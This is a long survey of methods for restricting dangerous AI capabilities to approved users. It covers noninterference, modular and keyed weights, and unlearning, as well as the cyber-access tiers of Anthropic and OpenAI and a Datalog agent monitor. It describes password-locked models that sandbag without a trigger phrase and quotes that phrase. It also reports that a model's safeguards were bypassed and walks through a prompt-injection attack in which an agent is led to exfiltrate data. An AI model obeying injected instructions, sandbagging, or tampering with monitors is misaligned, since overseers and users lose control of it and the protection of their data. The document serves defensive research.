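- At the start, asking for the folder leaks 4 bits. Naming a folder leaks only 0.84 bits on average, because it is the wrong folder 15 times out of 16.
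- The worst single query therefore leaks 4 bits, and the bound for two queries is 8 bits.
- An attacker who asks for the folder and then names it learns the secret, which is 12 bits.

The bound holds if I covers every belief that the attacker might reach while making queries. Here I is then 8 bits, and the bound for two queries becomes 16 bits. For a language model, the provider would have to find the most revealing question for someone who has already learnt almost everything else, as in the virologist's case.

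*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound without this gap, although for a different purpose. It protects a user's private document from a company whose model helps answer questions about it. A small model on the user's device reads the document and chooses each word of the answer with help from the company's model, which never receives the document. A program called a leakage ledger compares each choice with a public reference, which is what the system would have written without the document, and adds the difference to a running total. When the total reaches the leakage budget, the document stops influencing the answer.

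The ledger keeps a running total during the exchange, so its guarantee holds whatever the company already believes and however it behaves. Budgets add here too, so n answers with a budget of β each can leak at most nβ. High accuracy required a large budget. On mathematics problems whose numbers were hidden from the company's model, a very small local model got 41% right alone and 83% with an unlimited budget. The answers used 52 to 72 nats on average, and with 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed near what the company's model achieved without the numbers. Even with a budget of 4 nats, the guarantee allows up to a 34% chance of guessing a random six-digit code.

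A model provider could try the same accounting with V in place of the private document. The public reference would be the comparison model from the noninterference test, which is trained without the restricted virology. The ledger would record leakage for each word on which the full model departed from that reference. The provider would no longer need to guess what attackers believe or list the forbidden questions, but it would still have to train the comparison model. Like the noninterference test, the ledger would miss conclusions that both models can draw from public textbooks.

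## Compartments inside the model's weights, 2023 to 2026

A company that trains a coding assistant on its own software has much the same problem as the model provider. Each engineer is allowed to read only some of the code, but a model that learned from all of it could repeat any part to anyone. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this problem as a rule about training data.

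### Noninterference for training data

Tiwari's group divides the training data into domains and gives each user an access list a, which names the domains that may influence that user's answers. Take two training sets, D and D′, that match in every domain on the list but can differ in any other. A model satisfies noninterference if, for every prompt x and every answer y,

P(y | x, a, training on D) = P(y | x, a, training on D′)

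The rule compares probabilities, so it also works for models whose output is partly random. Under the rule, replacing every restricted virology paper with any other text must not change the probability of any answer the public receives.

*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same definition and extends it to groups. If several people share a session, the model may use only documents that all of them may read. This is the meet again, so a joint session between the laboratory and the security firm gets only public material.

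To satisfy the rule, Tiwari and colleagues freeze a model trained on public data and, for each domain, train a small add-on, called an expert, on that domain's data alone. When a user sends a prompt, a program picks the three most relevant experts from the domains on the user's access list and combines their predictions. Fine-tuning a separate model for each possible access list would also satisfy the rule, but 50 domains would require more than a quadrillion models.

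The choice of expert can leak information. Many mixture-of-experts models learn from all their training data which expert to use, so restricted data could affect the choice even if the user is allowed to access every expert on offer. The program therefore scores only the permitted domains, by comparing the prompt with a summary of each.

This separation reduces accuracy somewhat. A test on 50 Reddit forums, each treated as a domain, measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. An insecure model fine-tuned on all 50 forums had 48% lower perplexity than the public model. The experts reduced perplexity by 38% for a user with access to every forum and by 11.5% for a user with access to just one. On computer code, the experts reduced it by 44% to 62%, compared with roughly 75% for the insecure model.

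Wutschitz and colleagues got their best results by keeping restricted documents out of the weights. When a user asks a question, the model searches a library for relevant documents, but only among those the user may read. A model provider could put restricted virology papers in a library that only the laboratory and the agency can search. Changes to permissions would then take effect without retraining. Tiwari's group expects fine-tuning to work better when a model has to absorb a large body of material or combine several domains.

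Both papers aim to keep documents secret, which is different from withholding an ability. The company has what it wants if the coding assistant writes excellent code without having seen a secret project. But the provider's policy has failed if the public's model becomes excellent at virology, even if it never saw the restricted papers.

### A password in the prompt

A cheaper approach is to teach a single model to hide what it knows. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly on chosen problems unless the prompt contained a password. The training examples paired each problem with a weak model's answer, and paired the same problem with a strong model's answer when the password appeared before and after it. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak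 examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that other odd sentences would not unlock the model's full ability.

The provider's software could add such a password to the laboratory's prompts, but the virology knowledge would still be in the weights that serve everyone. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) states that an attacker who can fine-tune a password-locked model can recover the locked ability with only a few examples and without the password.

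### One removable module for each domain

Roland and colleagues published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in July 2026. The method gives each restricted domain some weights of its own.

Language models of the usual design, the transformer, pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that seems to hold much of the model's knowledge. GRAM keeps a large core block in each layer and adds a small module beside it for each domain. With the two domains of the running example, and h as the input to the block,

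output = core(h) + v × module_V(h) + c × module_C(h)

The provider sets v to 1 to unlock virology and to 0 to remove it, and does the same with c for hacking. The four cohorts then have these settings:

| Cohort | v | c |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 0 | 0 |
| The laboratory | 1 | 0 |
| The security firm | 0 | 1 |
| The agency | 1 | 1 |

For this to work, virology knowledge has to end up in the virology module. A training program calculates how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions, and this set of changes is called the gradient. Gradient routing lets the program decide which weights a given document may change. GRAM has a different rule for each kind of text:

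- On virology papers, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the result. The core and the other shared weights learn from it only some of the time, with a probability of 0.3 in the smallest experiment and 0.5 in the larger ones.
- On general text, the core always learns. With a probability of 0.2 to 0.5, the program also switches on a module chosen at random, which learns too. This trains the core to work well whether or not a module is active.

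A module setting between 0 and 1 gives partial access. As the researchers raised a module's setting, the model got steadily better in that module's domain, and its general performance stayed the same.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### What the compute ratio measures

The GRAM experiments measure loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next fragment of text better. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so the same small difference in loss can represent a little extra training or a great deal. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They compare the model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

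compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach this model's loss ÷ the baseline's whole training

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology papers reaches 3.1 at step 6,000. If GRAM with the virology module removed also has a loss of 3.1, its compute ratio is 0.6. A good method scores near 1 on general text and unlocked domains, and as low as possible on locked ones.

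The loss is an average over every word in a virology paper, including "the" and "of", so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the dangerous ability remains. In a few sample sentences, removing a module mostly made the model worse at predicting specialised words, such as "latency" in virology and "scission" in nuclear physics.

### Filtering, adapters and unlearning

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general training data was 16 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised private code. Each had about 40 million tokens. The researchers tested five profiles, one with every domain locked and four with a single domain unlocked, and compared GRAM with three other approaches:

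- Filtering trains a separate model for each profile and leaves out the locked domains' data, which here takes five times as much computing.
- Adapters are small add-ons, one per domain, trained after a general model is finished and frozen. The experiment used a common type called LoRA.
- Unlearning starts with a model trained on everything and tries to suppress the locked domains afterwards. The method tested, MaxEnt, pushes the model's predictions on those domains towards random guesses.

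GRAM and the adapters nearly matched the results of filtering on general text, unlocked domains and locked domains, using a fifth of the computing. Unlearning also produced low scores on locked domains, but a little fine-tuning mostly reversed this effect.

An earlier test on two million children's stories shows the same pattern. Each story has one of 48 topics, and the researchers restricted four of them. These are the average compute ratios:

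| Method | General stories | Unlocked topics | Locked topics | Locked topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The adapters scored lowest on locked topics, but they also did worst on general stories, so some of the difference may come from a weaker model overall.

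GRAM did better than the adapters when several domains were unlocked together. With all four modules on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. Adding all four adapters made the model worse in every domain. The agency's profile is the join of the laboratory's and the firm's, so with GRAM the provider can produce it by turning on both modules. One training run with four modules gives 16 profiles, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

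### When half the labels are missing

These results assume that every document has a correct label, which is unlikely with real training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering and adapters they treated unlabelled documents as general text, so unlabelled virology papers helped to train the public's model. For GRAM they switched on every module whenever a document had no label, and let all the weights learn from it. They also had to make the modules much smaller than before to get good results. With every restricted domain locked, the scores were:

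| Method | General text | Locked domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | about the same as filtering | 0.85 |

The likely reason is an effect called absorption. Once the virology module has been trained on labelled papers, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too. Shilov's group had measured this in a forerunner of GRAM, using a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They tried to confine Spanish to a removable part of the model, but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed that part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak into the rest of the model was therefore equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish, whereas a filter that missed those tokens would have let all of them into the training data.

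Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from medicine, but Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more biology than a strict filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and it kept more knowledge of those three subjects. It needed about 5% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

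The half-labelled test also left out labels regardless of the documents' content. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of document repeatedly, such as reports on farm animals that contain virology. If the virology module is never trained on a labelled example of that kind, absorption may not work as well. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the questions they have not yet studied.

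### Larger models and small attacks

The researchers also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on locked domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while large models learn more that is specific to a domain and so miss more when they never see its data.

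Larger models are still better at the locked domains in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out, so this result does not mean that they are safer. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and the baselines improve as they grow. An attacker will care about how capable the public's model is in virology, not how it compares with a version they can't use.

There is also less evidence for the largest models, because each method was run only once at 2 billion weights and once at 5 billion. At the largest size, the researchers changed a detail of GRAM's training, and this made its score on unlocked virology unusually high. They have not tried turning a GRAM model into a chat assistant, and they don't know whether that further training would weaken the separation.

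The fine-tuning test gave the attacker only 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each locked domain, regardless of model size. That is more than a fifth of the domain data that ordinary training would have used for the smallest model, and about 0.2% for the largest. The attack worked less well on larger models, but the attacker also had a smaller share of the domain data for them. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of a locked ability even from filtered models.

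In a longer attack, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on biology until each was as good at it as a model with no biology removed. This took 13 million tokens after unlearning, 85 to 92 million after filtering and 92 million after their own method. Removing a capability with their method therefore leaves an attacker with about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. An attacker with only query access can't run this attack unless the provider also sells fine-tuning.

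### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues try to protect a restricted ability even when everybody has the weights. Their tiered language models, published in June 2026, use a secret key that lists pairs of components to swap between layers. Making the swaps rearranges the weights of an ordinary public model into a second model that has the restricted ability. The swaps move about 5% of the weights, and the key for a model with 650 million weights takes up about 13 kilobytes.

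The developer first trains both arrangements on public text so that each works as a language model. The developer then puts the weights in the secret arrangement and fine-tunes only the movable ones on restricted data. A penalty discourages changes to the public arrangement's predictions.

In one test, the researchers taught 400 made-up biographies to a model with 180 million weights. The model recalled all 400 with the key and none without it. An attacker who fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies recovered none of the other half. Knowing 90% of the key was almost useless.

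Invented biographies are the easiest case, because nobody can work out a fictional person's salary from public text. The method also has no cryptographic proof of security. Fine-tuning leaves traces in the movable weights, so a simple detector could partly identify which weights are movable, though not how the key rearranges them. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, so a leaked key would permanently unlock those copies.

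This method can have several keys, but each tier includes everything in the tiers below it. It could serve the public, then the laboratory with {V}, then the agency with {V, C}, but that order has no tier for the security firm, which should have {C} alone. GRAM's independent switches can produce all four access levels in the diamond, but they offer no protection if the provider publishes the weights with the modules still in them.

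### Why GRAM does not satisfy noninterference

In GRAM, the provider switches off the virology module for the public, so the module doesn't affect the public's answers. A noninterference proof also requires that restricted documents never affect the public part of the model during training, but in GRAM they can do so in two ways.

Restricted papers directly change the shared weights whenever the training program leaves those weights unfrozen. In its short description of GRAM, Anthropic says the shared weights are frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in the experiments they were frozen only 50% to 70% of the time.

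Restricted papers can also influence the core indirectly. The program sometimes switches on the virology module during general training, and what the module has learned from those papers then affects how the core changes, even if the core itself never learns from a virology paper.

The two routes are there because they make the model better. In the children's-stories test, Roland and colleagues varied how often restricted stories changed the shared weights:

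| How often restricted stories changed the shared weights | General stories | Unlocked topics | Locked topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Closing the direct route makes locked topics harder to predict, but it also makes the model worse at everything else. Closing the indirect route mainly hurts users with an unlocked domain. When the program never switched on a module during general training, the score on general stories was 0.98 with the modules removed and 0.87 with one active, so the public's model would be fine but the laboratory's would be worse at ordinary tasks. Each series varied one setting and kept the other above zero, so neither includes a model with both routes closed.

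Other methods that share weights have the same difficulty. In the tiered language models, restricted fine-tuning changes weights that the public arrangement also uses, and the penalty only limits the effect on the public arrangement's answers. Tiwari and colleagues propose a looser rule, ε-noninterference, that might suit these methods better. Under this rule, changing the restricted data may make any set of answers at most e^ε times more or less likely. But Roland's group gives no value of ε for GRAM, only a measured similarity to filtered models, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee about every prompt.

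A provider that wants a proof can use adapters, because training them doesn't change the general model that the public uses. At 800 million weights, the adapters did about as well as GRAM. Adapters combine badly, but a provider with four cohorts could train a third adapter on both domains for the agency. GRAM becomes more attractive when the provider has many combinations to serve or many labels are missing.

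### Missing data and remaining ability

The filtered models in the children's-stories test correspond to a public model trained with perfect labels and unaffected by any restricted document. One of them never trained on stories with the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit", but it scored 0.65 on them. The average across all the topics withheld from the filtered models was 0.78. The filtered models predicted the withheld stories as well as the baseline did after roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its training.

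Much of this is probably ordinary English and the usual structure of a children's story, which a model can learn just as well from the other topics. In one example, Roland and colleagues asked the models to continue a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside before dawn. The baseline wrote about a spaceship and a green alien. A model that had never trained on alien stories could still tell a story, but it wrote about a little robot that jumps out of a broomstick.

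Users denied access to some data can still get more than grammar from the data they are allowed to use. Tiwari and colleagues tested users who had no access to the forum a text came from. When these users had access to enough other forums, their best improvement in perplexity was only 8% lower than for users who might also have access to the source forum. For Python code, it was 4% lower.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) found the same effect with individual facts. They trained a model on about six million Wikipedia articles, giving each article its own set of removable neurons alongside a shared part that learned from all of them. They then compared removing an article's neurons with retraining the model without the article. Both methods removed some facts that appeared in only one article. But for other such facts, the retrained model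 still preferred the correct answer to plausible wrong ones, although it had never read the article. Ghosal and colleagues call these inferred facts, because the model can apparently work them out from other articles.

The restricted fact about mutation M could belong to either group. If only restricted papers report it and nothing else points to it, leaving out those papers removes it. If public papers on antibodies and related viruses imply it, the public's model may infer it anyway. Noninterference would hold in both cases, so blocking the flow of restricted data doesn't guarantee that the public's model lacks the capability.

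None of these experiments shows how much dangerous ability would remain in a large model. Roland's group measured how well models predict virology papers, which may be a poor guide to whether they can help someone modify a virus. A provider would have to test the filtered model on virology tasks and also check which data it had learned from.

Entanglement makes this worse, because the provider can't solve the problem just by filtering more. To stop the public's model from inferring the fact about M, the provider could also leave out the public papers on antibodies, but the biology student needs those. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps substantially with a useful one, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method". Even the children's stories they used are slightly entangled, since the model got better at general stories when restricted ones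 could change the shared weights. Learning some storytelling from the alien stories seems harmless, but if training on restricted virology papers improves a model's general biology, it is much harder to decide which part of the improvement to release to the public.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge, for example by pasting virology papers into a prompt and asking the public's model to reason from them. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong argued that removal still helps, because an attacker would have to find the material and feed in perhaps millions of tokens of it. The provider could also watch for such material in prompts, but it would then again rely on a filter outside the weights.

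## Labels and tiers placed around the model, 2025 to 2026

The access programmes that developers run today don't divide the weights. They leave one model whole and control which answers it gives to whom. Wybitul set out the general plan in May 2025. With help from experts, the developer sorts the model's possible answers into categories and decides what proof a user must show for each one. Software then classifies each answer as the model produces it, and checks whether the user has shown the right proof. The example for pathogen biology has three categories:

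| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

An immunologist who asks which features of viral surface proteins antibodies recognise would get an answer after showing a certificate once, but someone who only claims to be an immunologist would not. Proof of identity is weak evidence of good intentions, since attackers can also have valid passports. Wybitul recommends identity checks, which cost less than $2 per user, mainly because they leave a record for investigators and may deter some people.

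If the developer demands proof only for questions it would otherwise refuse, no honest user is worse off, and some get answers they would have been denied. To stop attackers who break a forbidden question into mundane ones, the developer must also demand proof for questions that anyone can ask now, which burdens honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Existing filters mistakenly refuse about 0.5%. The average understates the burden on some users, because most people never ask about pathogens. A biology student would constantly be asked for proof and probably has no certificate.

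Wybitul's plan is an access rule. It puts a label on each answer but checks the label only once, when the answer goes to the person who asked.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Developers have built their most detailed programmes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. For six months, Anthropic gave defenders more access through two separate schemes. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for cybersecurity, and the first Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on other models for vetted teams. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security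 Teams* (2026).

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
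| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers and changes only the safeguards around them. It bars all users from some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still get refusals for work that their tier allows.

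An individual applies with a photo ID, while a penetration-testing firm might show an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier. Anthropic's Red Team tier also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. From December 15, 2026, the Defense tier will no longer accept API keys, which the higher tiers already reject. This is sensible because anyone who copies a key can pose as the principal it belongs to.

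Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already had an exemption for certain models may use the programme for internal work without data retention. Anthropic would then have no stored history of their requests to check for ones that seem harmless individually but are harmful in combination.

In an earlier version of its rules, from October, Anthropic listed reasons for rejecting an applicant, including the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on. Anthropic can't follow an answer after releasing it, so it judges information flow before granting access, by estimating where the answers are likely to go.

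### OpenAI's switch for each request

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work such as malware analysis and a Red tier for advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The two tiers replaced three levels of access to GPT-5.5, the most permissive of which was a separate cyber model.

What a Daybreak tier unlocks depends on the model. At the end of November 2026 the main rules were:

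| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

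The exception is a Blue user whose organisation has Red approval. That user can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra than an equally qualified Blue user at a firm without that approval. So the capability profile here depends on the combination of person, employer and model.

Approval takes effect only when an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular users or projects and it is on for the request in question. This resembles Sandhu's sessions, in which a user with a high clearance can choose to work at a lower level. The switch should prevent some accidents, since an engineer who forgets to turn it on gets the ordinary safeguards. A file written in one of Sandhu's high sessions keeps its high label, but OpenAI's rules describe no label that stays with an answer.

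OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak, embed it in a product or give outsiders access to it. These rules clearly cover a firm that lets its customers prompt the model. They less clearly cover a firm that emails a customer one of the model's answers, because the customer receives information but not access.

User vetting can fail even if the filters work. OpenAI requires individuals to prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, but it disclosed that a technical fault had affected its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. A proof that every answer complies with the user's profile would not have revealed this fault, because the error was in how profiles were assigned.

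OpenAI has a separate programme for biology, announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The company offers GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to trusted developers who build defences such as early detection and screening, and to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefense missions. One partner is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which ran the Nth Country Experiment. The announcement describes who may apply and for what purposes, but contains no rules about passing outputs on, keeping data or combining biology with cybersecurity.

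### Customers the government approved

The US government began choosing the cohorts itself in June 2026. On the 12th, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

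The order is easy to write as a policy with foreign nationals in one cohort and Americans in another, but Anthropic presumably had no reliable record of its users' nationalities. A gate that can't distinguish two cohorts has to give both the meet of their profiles, which in this case was nothing.

A failed safeguard had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

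Two weeks later the government switched to lists of approved customers. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, while Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, OpenAI's list had roughly 20 customers, whom the company did not name. The German broadcaster DW cited a report that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5.

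The broadest restrictions did not last long. Fable 5 became widely available again on June 30, and by the end of November OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that customers could use under standard safeguards, without Daybreak approval.

A list of approved organisations is the easiest policy to enforce, because software only has to look up a name. An auditor could confirm that only listed organisations had used Mythos 5, but not that they were the right ones, because, as DW noted, the administration had not revealed its criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

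### One programme, line by line

Anthropic publishes enough detail about its programme to write it as a flow policy. The running example has a single domain, C, for offensive cybersecurity, but this policy needs three: D for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards block, R for offensive testing, and S for testing critical systems.

| Part of the policy | Published rule | As a flow rule |
|---|---|---|
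| Principals | Anthropic approves an organisation, whose administrator usually assigns access to a workspace or role | The principal is a user in a particular workspace or role |
| Profiles | No grant, Defense, Red Team, Specialized | ∅ ⊂ {D} ⊂ {D, R} ⊂ {D, R, S} |
| Other domains | Biology safeguards apply in every tier | No profile contains V |
| Gate | Safeguards depend on the tier | Release an answer only if the profile contains its label |
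| Banned activities | Extortion and others, in every tier | These answers have a label that no profile contains |
| Internal use | Members may work on their own code, products and infrastructure | Answers may flow into the organisation's own security work |
| Managed service | With separate approval, clients receive finished work that staff have reviewed | Answer → staff reviewer → client |
| Constrained product | With separate approval and Defense access, clients use a defensive product but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Answer → product → client |
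| Other customer products | Not yet available | No flow to the client |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Members' data also flows to Anthropic |

The third column involves some interpretation. Anthropic doesn't publish labels for answers, and its filters may classify a whole request instead of sorting the answer into D, R or S.

The tiers form a chain, unlike the diamond in the running example, so pooling is simpler. If a Defense user and a Red Team user share everything, together they have the Red Team profile, which Anthropic has at least vetted the Red Team user to hold.

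The published rules leave several flows undecided. Suppose a red teamer gets the model to write a working exploit, then includes it in a report for colleagues who have only Defense access or no grant. Anthropic limits who may prompt the model at each tier, but its guide doesn't specify which colleagues may read the results. Members also accept separate terms, which may be stricter. Banning every such report would be impractical, because the engineers who repair the flaw need to know what it is. A flow policy would need a declassification rule, such as letting engineers read a description of the flaw but not the exploit.

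The managed-service rule is more explicit, but it has the limit that Rushby described for gates. It requires information to pass through a member of staff without specifying what that person must remove, so a findings report could include an exploit to prove that the flaw is real.

Under the guide, organisations with two tiers should keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account. That separates the permissions, but the guide has no rule for a file that someone saves from a Red Team workspace and opens in a Defense one. Bell–LaPadula labels would prevent this, because the file would keep the label {D, R} and a program with the label {D} could not open it.

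Anthropic's programme can't produce the profile {V, C} by itself, because it never relaxes the biology safeguards. But a company could have Red Team access from Anthropic and GPT-Rosalind from OpenAI. Each provider's records would show only the profile it had approved, not the join of the two. The published rules of the two programmes don't cover this case. OpenAI's pages also don't cover an organisation that has both Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind, although OpenAI could check for that combination itself.

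### Labels that software can follow

Most of these gaps concern information after it leaves the model, where software can sometimes help. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions such as reading files, searching databases and sending email. Each action passes through ordinary software, which can record, label or block it.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that does this. They treat the model as a black box that may attempt anything, so the guarantee doesn't depend on its good behaviour. Their main example is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads:

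1. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor.
2. The agent reads the document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger.
3. The agent obeys and reads a confidential file.
4. The agent tries to email the stranger.

FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event, and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Before an email goes out, the monitor follows the arrows back to see what it depends on. For example, it would block an email that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, but allow one that depends only on public information. The monitor therefore can't decide from the tool's name alone.

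The rules are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists developed for querying databases. For the running example, three lines would be enough:

```
Carries(e, d) :- Source(e, d).
Carries(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, f), Carries(f, d).
Deny(a) :- Send(a, p), Carries(a, d), not Cleared(p, d).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first line makes an event e carry domain d if somebody has labelled e as a source of d. The second makes e carry d if it depends on another event f that carries d. An event therefore collects the labels of everything it depends on, which is Denning's join rule. The third line denies an action a that would send domain d to a principal p who isn't cleared for d, as the Bell–LaPadula write rule does.

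Suppose the laboratory's agent reads a restricted paper labelled {V}, writes a summary and tries to email it to the security firm. The summary depends on the paper and the email depends on the summary, so the email carries V. The firm isn't cleared for V, so the monitor blocks the email. The monitor would let the agent send the same summary to the government agency.

A policy can also require that something else happen first. Palumbo and colleagues give a rule that denies a protected action unless the record contains an approval. Anthropic's managed-service rule could take this form, in which case the monitor would hold back any deliverable that no staff member had reviewed. The monitor could verify that a reviewer had clicked "approve", but not that they had read the deliverable.

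A Datalog query always produces an answer on a finite set of facts, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. This is consistent with Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's proof that no algorithm can decide whether permissions will spread, because that problem covers every possible future of a system. FORGE only has to decide whether to allow the next action, given what has already happened.

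The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are true. If someone labels the restricted paper ∅, or the software misses an arrow, the monitor will correctly apply the rules to the wrong facts. The policy must also express what its author intended, and it must not let the agent change the policy or tamper with the monitor. If the policy gets some of its facts from a classifier, the result is only as reliable as the classifier.

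Palumbo and colleagues also tested whether agents could still do useful work. On AgentDojo, which measures how agents cope with prompt injection, agents kept substantially more of their ability to complete tasks under FORGE than under information-flow control. The extra flexibility didn't noticeably weaken security against those attacks, since the difference in how often they succeeded was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. But prompt injection is a different threat from a member of the public who wants help with virology for themselves.

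Label creep can return on a smaller scale. If the monitor assumes that everything an agent has read may influence everything it does next, an agent that reads one {V} paper can no longer email the security firm, even to arrange a meeting time. The laboratory can deal with this by starting a new agent with an empty record, but it has no equivalent remedy for what a model learned in training.

### Knowledge that arrives without a label

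The monitor works well for capabilities that depend on something outside the model. A provider could put restricted virology papers in a labelled library, or require clearance for a program that designs proteins. If the monitor intercepts every call, the provider can prove that no public account ever opened the library or ran the program.

Suppose a member of the public asks the model how mutation M helps a virus evade antibodies, and the model answers from memory. The record shows no restricted source, because the question came from the public and the model opened no file. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so the answer doesn't carry V, and the monitor lets the restricted fact through to the public even though every rule worked correctly.

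Treating the weights as a source labelled {V, C} would only bring back label creep, because every answer depends on the weights and would inherit both labels. The provider could instead use a classifier to label each answer, but Anthropic and OpenAI already use such filters.

Labels on tools are also less useful when the model is more capable. Restricting a program that finds vulnerabilities hinders a model that can't find them itself much more than it hinders a model such as Mythos, which may be able to write its own program or find them by reading the code. The cybersecurity programmes exist mainly because the ability to find vulnerabilities is in the model's weights.

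Wybitul suggested a way to label such knowledge. The developer would concentrate virology in its own module and train the model to activate that module only when an answer needs it. When the module activated, software outside the model would check the user's credentials and block the answer if they were missing. An attacker who tricked the model into leaving the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to the virology knowledge.

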